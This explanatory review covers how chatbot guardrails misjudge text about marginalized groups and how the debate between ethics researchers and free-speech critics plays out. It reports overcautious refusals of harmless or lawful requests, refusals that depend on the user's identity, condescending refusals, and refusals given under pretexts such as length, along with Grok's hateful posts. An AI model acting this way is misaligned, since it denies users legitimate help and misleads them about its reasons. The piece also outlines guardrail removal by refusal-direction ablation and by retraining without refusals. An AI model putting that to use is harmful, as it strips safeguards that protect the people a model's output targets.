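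The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. They made fewer such mistakes on plots and synopses than on short comments, so people who write fiction with a chatbot may be somewhat less affected.

### Slurs that a group has taken back

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are the hardest case for any of these systems because the same sentence can be a greeting or an attack, depending on who wrote it.

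Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts, with 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word. Annotators from the groups concerned judged, by majority vote, that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

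WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one, so on these posts it did little more than detect slurs. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts, but a user who pastes in such a post and asks what it means might well trigger it.

Chance and Chang also added a line to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language is allowed. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma hadn't become any better at telling the two apart. That seems a little harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but an operator who added the line would still let more reclaimed speech through at the risk of missing more real abuse.

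All the systems did worst on the n-word, which Chance and Chang see as a burden on Black users. But the posts come from an earlier study, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, in which Black annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed. A majority vote among people who disagree that much is a weak standard for calling a model wrong.

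The earlier study has firmer evidence on Perspective API. Annotators said whether they would want a post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For the n-word, the service's scores differed from the annotators' verdicts by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the annotators imagined a Black author, but by only 0.14 when they imagined someone else. In effect, the service scored every post as if an outsider had written it. It also gave a high score to a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is spelled like the anti-gay slur.

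Systems differ in how they treat slurs. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to context. Fasching and Lelkes found in the underlying paper, *Model-Dependent Moderation*, that seven systems often reached different verdicts on the same content. Whether a joke between friends gets through may depend mainly on which company's system checks it.

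### When the answer depends on who asks

Besides misjudging text, a chatbot can refuse a request from one person and grant the same request to another. A developer could therefore fix every mistake about the word "Muslim" and still have a chatbot that is less helpful to Muslims.

Slang is part of the message and also hints at who is typing. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 replied to LGBTQ+ slang with more negative emotion. Prompts that assumed everyone is straight could trigger safety measures, which made the replies neutral or corrective.

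Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, isolated the effect of the user's identity on refusals. They began each conversation with GPT-3.5 by introducing an invented user, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. The model refused more often when users asked for arguments for the opposing political side. It refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments from liberal users, but 44% from conservative ones. For liberal arguments, it refused 68% of requests from conservatives and 40% from liberals.

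It also refused women more often than men when they asked for forbidden information, such as how to cheat on a test, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups on every kind of request. For no obvious safety reason, it refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5 to 10 percentage points depending on the request.

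The results for forbidden information are less reliable than the political ones. GPT-3.5 itself wrote the biographies, five for each group. When the researchers swapped one set of Black or white users for another set of the same race, the refusal rate changed significantly for forbidden information but not for political requests. Some of the gap between women and men could therefore come from details in a few biographies.

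In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested chatbots on quiz questions, most of which gave no reason to refuse anyone. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of them when a short biography described a foreign user with little education and poor English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it told the user that the question seemed to lie outside the experience of life in a small village. The researchers classed 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users as condescending or mocking.

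GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap in refusals, although they too gave less educated users fewer correct answers on a test of common misconceptions. The refusals therefore seem to be a fault of one model more than of guardrails in general. Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But a chatbot with memory may gather the same facts from earlier conversations.

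The MIT Center for Constructive Communication, where the researchers work, publicised these findings in 2026 as a study of "state-of-the-art" chatbots. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 is older still, so current chatbots may not treat Chargers fans or villagers in the same way. The studies of Llama Guard and other guard models are newer, but they measure which sentences a program flags, and a flagged sentence leads to a refusal only if a developer connects that program to a chatbot. The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas is closer to what users see because it measured refusals directly, though in open models that are mostly small.

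### Ways to block less harmless speech

Stranisci and colleagues worry that opponents of hate-speech rules will misuse their findings, and they want better guardrails, not fewer. They propose that anyone who releases a filter's word list also publish how often it flags text about each group. This would take little effort, and it would expose a list that removes 42% of the text in one dialect and 6% in another. But raw rates can mislead if some groups are mentioned more often in abuse or pornography. Proebsting and colleagues' measure is better for this purpose because it leaves out text that a guardrail should flag.

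Dodge and colleagues go further and advise developers not to use blocklists on web data. The newer audit partly supports this advice, because the old C4 blocklist had one of the widest gaps between transgender and cisgender mentions, while Dolma's classifier had almost no gap.

Another proposal is to have members of the affected groups label the data or help write the policy. They would catch errors that outsiders make, such as reading African American English as rude. But they won't agree on a single right answer, as the quarrel over the n-word shows. Chance and colleagues argue that developers should treat such disagreement as information about a community, not as noise. A developer could keep the full range of opinions instead of a majority vote, but the chatbot still has to answer or refuse, so someone has to decide how much disagreement is enough to allow a sentence.

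Many researchers also want guardrails to consider context. Written definitions alone did not do this reliably. In the reclaimed-slur test, they improved the judgements of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3. Chance and Chang would send cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. This could work for a forum, but not for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

A chatbot could let users say who they are so that it can interpret their words accordingly. This would help with reclaimed slurs if the chatbot used the information well, but it could backfire, as Haq and Saldías found when users said they were Black.

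## Where do ethics researchers and anti-censorship critics disagree?

Ethics researchers and anti-censorship critics both complain that chatbots refuse too much, but the critics don't all want the same thing. Free-speech scholars want clearer and narrower rules. Political opponents of "woke AI" object to what they see as left-wing rules, and some developers would prefer no refusals at all.

### What the critics want

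The most detailed case comes from The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University. It calls safeguards "natural and necessary" because people could otherwise use chatbots to incite violence or produce child abuse material. But it fears that refusals to help with lawful speech will set unstated limits on what people can debate, since hundreds of millions of people now research and write with chatbots.

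The think tank judges companies by a test from international human rights law. A rule that restricts speech should be clear, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and restrict no more than that aim requires. It concedes that the law binds states, not companies, but the law offers a single standard for products that people use worldwide. Seven of the eight companies in the study had rules on hate speech, and none of them passed the test. Google's policy banned "hatred or hate speech" without saying whom it protected. Only Mistral AI, a French company, gave a precise list of protected groups.

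In August and September 2025 the think tank also sent a model from each company 64 prompts about disputes such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments. It requested one side's arguments in 24 prompts and a Facebook post taking a side in the other 40. The table shows the share of prompts that each model answered as asked.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company in 2024 |
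|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 (each) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

The 2024 test used fewer prompts, so the comparison is rough. But by 2025 the American and French models wrote every argument in the test and refused only some of the ready-made posts. The two Chinese models refused to write some arguments, all on subjects sensitive in China.

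Political opponents of "woke AI" instead accuse companies of building left-wing views into their models and calling it safety. President Trump acted on this accusation in July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers, and cites a model that changed the race of the Founding Fathers in pictures.

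Officials have spent more than a year turning the order into contract terms. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of a draft from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, including its "unbiased AI principles". Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the agency then made some of the changes industry had requested, and that its new contract language was due to take effect on 19 October. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that days later the Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers supporting the order's two principles.

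Other critics remove the guardrails themselves. In 2023 Eric Hartford, an independent developer, deleted the refusals from a collection of sample replies and trained an open model on the rest, so it had few refusals to imitate. Hartford argued that a computer should do what its owner wants, that popular chatbots reflect the outlook of American companies, and that novelists need chatbots that will write villains. He argued that anyone who wanted guardrails could add their own to an unrestricted model.

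Andy Arditi and colleagues found a cheaper method in 2024. They compared a model's internal state on harmful and harmless requests, took the average difference as a direction *r* of length 1, and removed it:

new state = old state − (old state · *r*) *r*

The model then stopped refusing almost all requests, including those unrelated to politics. This works only on models that people can download, but users of those models can largely choose whether to keep the company's rules on refusal.

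### Gemini's Vikings and Grok's Hitler

In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini tended not to draw white people, even when they asked for Vikings, British kings or Nazi soldiers. Google paused the feature and said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

Many critics blamed AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, replied in TIME that Google had failed to apply the lessons of her field. Ethicists tell developers to work out in advance who will use a system and for what, and requests for historical pictures were easy to foresee. She also told the Washington Post that developers should curate their training data well instead of patching the results.

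Mitchell explains the blunder convincingly, but the critics are still partly right. Somebody at Google had decided that pictures should include several races even when the user hadn't asked for that. Ethics researchers can defend the decision, since a model that draws only white doctors also misleads people. It was still a decision about values, and users couldn't see that Google had made it.

Google then became more cautious. Some weeks later, Gizmodo asked five chatbots 20 controversial questions, in a test that Quartz republished. Gemini declined to answer ten, including "Where is Gaza", a refusal that helps neither side of that conflict. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined three each, and Grok declined none. Twenty questions are too few to rank the companies.

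Elon Musk started xAI, Grok's developer, to build what he called an "anti-woke chatbot". In early July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts, removed the line and later apologised. It blamed an update that for 16 hours had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones, under instructions to match their tone and not be afraid to offend people.

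The episode supports the ethics researchers' view that a model trained on web text needs some restraint. But it doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer guardrails, because xAI had also told Grok to imitate the people it was answering. Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 answered 95% of the think tank's prompts, and neither is known for producing praise of Hitler. Mitchell's criticism of Gemini also fits Grok rather well, since in both cases the developer applied a blunt instruction to every request and gave too little thought to what people would ask.

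About two months after the posts, Grok came first in the think tank's ranking of "free-speech culture", with 65% of the points. None of the ranking's seven categories measured hateful output. xAI got the highest marks for its terms of service, although it was the only company with no hate-speech rules.

### Vague rules and silent changes

Both sides complain that outsiders can't tell why a chatbot refuses a request. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, accepts that chatbots need safety measures. But when she asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published reports on the use of AI in the Gaza war, it refused and gave only "blocked content" as the reason, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied.

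Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time. Two of them, Danaé Metaxa and Sorelle Friedler, also worked on the audit of moderation services by Proebsting and colleagues. Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. Encyclopedia text contains little that a model would refuse to repeat, and refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

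OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less, and Dai and colleagues take the drop as confirmation. But GPT-4.1 blamed the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals the rates are

GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

so the two models may hardly have differed in how often they refused for other reasons. Length may sometimes have been a pretext. GPT-4.1 called an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, too long to repeat, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

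AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't increase. Each topic has only about ten articles, so four extra refusals could account for the jump. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion articles to refusing 20%, with new refusals for "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". That week the Texas legislature passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills.

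Dai and colleagues then sent several articles 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control article about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had accepted that article before. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably did increase. However, a model that refuses an article 75% of the time still accepts it one time in four, so the single runs from earlier weeks are a weak baseline, and any link to Texas is speculation.

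OpenAI's announced policy changed as well. In February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office, the company said it would prioritize "intellectual freedom". With GPT-5 that August, it introduced "safe completions", which are partial or more general answers in place of flat refusals. The Future of Free Speech welcomes this as a constructive alternative. Dai and colleagues are more worried, because a user may not notice that something is missing. Some models agreed to repeat an article and then stopped partway through. AI Watchman doesn't count such replies as refusals, so its refusal rate for GPT-5 may be too low.

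Asking a chatbot why it refused doesn't help much. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by requesting flyers and poems against governments and leaders. Some models refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote one against Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board found no sign that such a policy existed.

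### Is a refusal censorship?

A chatbot that declines to write a leaflet doesn't stop anyone from writing it themselves. Philosophers have also traditionally understood free speech as a right against governments, as Brown (2026) explains in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*. But some argue that large social media companies must respect it too, because they control so much of the public's attention. If people come to depend on a few chatbots for information, the same argument could apply to those chatbots.

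American law gives the companies strong protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression under the First Amendment. Brown reasons that keeping a chatbot from saying certain things is arguably expression too, but notes that users may see no message in a guardrail that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current doctrine protects both AI output and moderation choices, and would therefore threaten both Texas's law against viewpoint-based moderation and New York's law on hateful conduct online.

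The free-speech scholars sometimes oppose the politicians who share their complaint. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy in 2026 that could make a company's liability depend on whether its chatbot's answers reflect "ideological objectives". In *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*, Kazaryan (2026) objected on behalf of The Future of Free Speech that the commission would end up ruling on which answers to contested questions are true. She added that the government is not allowed to force a private speaker to be balanced. The "woke AI" order is probably easier to defend legally, because a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what companies publish.

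Some ethics researchers use the word "censorship" themselves, as Dai and colleagues do when they call the blocking of lawful speech out of fear of liability "collateral censorship". The deeper disagreement is about when a hateful text does harm. The free-speech scholars draw on United Nations guidance whose criteria include how far speech spreads and how likely it is to cause harm. They point out that a chatbot's reply goes to one person who asked for it, and they think a company needs a better reason for refusing than that the text is hateful. Corvi and colleagues place the harm at the moment of generation, so for them it makes no difference that the reply is private. The developers seem to be between these positions, since most of their models wrote arguments more readily than posts for Facebook.

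### Whose speech is lost?

Opponents of "woke AI" worry mostly about how chatbots treat conservative opinions, while ethics researchers worry mostly about how they treat speech by or about marginalized people. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech thinks debates about partisan bias "miss the bigger story", which is whether chatbots will help people find competing views at all.

The ethics researchers' own data partly support the political critics. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the student readers wanted to keep 54 sentences because removing them would lose a political viewpoint, and 37 because removing them would harm a group's representation. One of the 54 accused the Democrats of using asylum as a pretext to let in "massive numbers of foreigners". No pretraining filter flagged it, but all three guard models did. The sample wasn't representative, so the counts don't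 show which loss is more common, but they suggest that the same guard models suppress both kinds of speech.

One refusal can also suppress both a political opinion and a minority's voice, as it would if a chatbot refused to write a protest flyer for a Uyghur exile. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the articles on subjects sensitive in China, a category that includes the persecution of Uyghurs. The Oversight Board found that models refused 34% of requests for material criticising governments that restrict speech, but 14% for more permissive governments, although it sent the requests from Australia. The Board can't tell whether any company intended this.

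Stranisci and colleagues have reason to worry that opponents of hate-speech laws will misuse their findings, because a politician could easily quote the students' verdicts without mentioning how the researchers chose the sentences. But the risk of misuse doesn't refute the critics, least of all free-speech scholars who accept that safeguards are necessary. A guard model that flags harmless text about transgender people is wrong no matter who points it out. To answer a critic who wants to abolish guardrails, researchers would have to show that the hatred guardrails prevent outweighs the speech they block, which the audit didn't measure.

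### Can a chatbot be neutral?

The "woke AI" order assumes that a chatbot can be neutral. Ethics researchers tend to doubt this, and Dai and colleagues write that refusals always reflect particular values. Removing the guardrails wouldn't make a chatbot neutral, because models also pick up the dominant views in their training text, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *Stochastic Parrots*.

The order's two principles can also conflict. If some voters believe that vaccines contain microchips, a truth-seeking chatbot should tell them they are wrong, while one that never takes sides would present both opinions. The order also takes a side by singling out diversity policies as an ideology.

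Some models can be more slanted than others, even if perfect neutrality is impossible. A researcher can test for slant by sending a model pairs of opposing requests and comparing the refusals, without deciding who is right. The Future of Free Speech wrote prompts for both sides of many disputes, such as whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, but its published scores add the two sides together. Comparing the two sides would be a useful next step. The comparison would work less well where one request is more harmful than its opposite, and people often disagree about which requests are more harmful.

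### Who should write the rules?

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, objects that AI companies currently define the harm, design the tests and publish the results themselves. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, would prefer something like European food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities check that the standard is met.

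Such a law would be easier to write for self-harm than for hatred, because people agree more about self-harm. It would also give power to whoever governs. The "woke AI" order targets some of the measures that many ethics researchers want, and Dai and colleagues note that China requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

Hartford would leave the choice to users. That makes sense for a novelist whose villain needs to sound vile, but less so for the leaflet about Muslim families, because a user who agrees to read abuse can't agree to it on behalf of the people it targets.

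Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult members of affected groups on how the training data represent them. Conservatives might ask why nobody consults them too. An ethics researcher could reply that the people most hurt by hatred should have the most say, but someone would still have to decide who those people are.

Some proposals could work under any of these arrangements. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer, and to publish their responses to government demands. Independent researchers could also keep checking for unannounced changes. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly on DeepSeek and two OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees, a trivial amount for the companies but hard for a university group to afford without steady funding.
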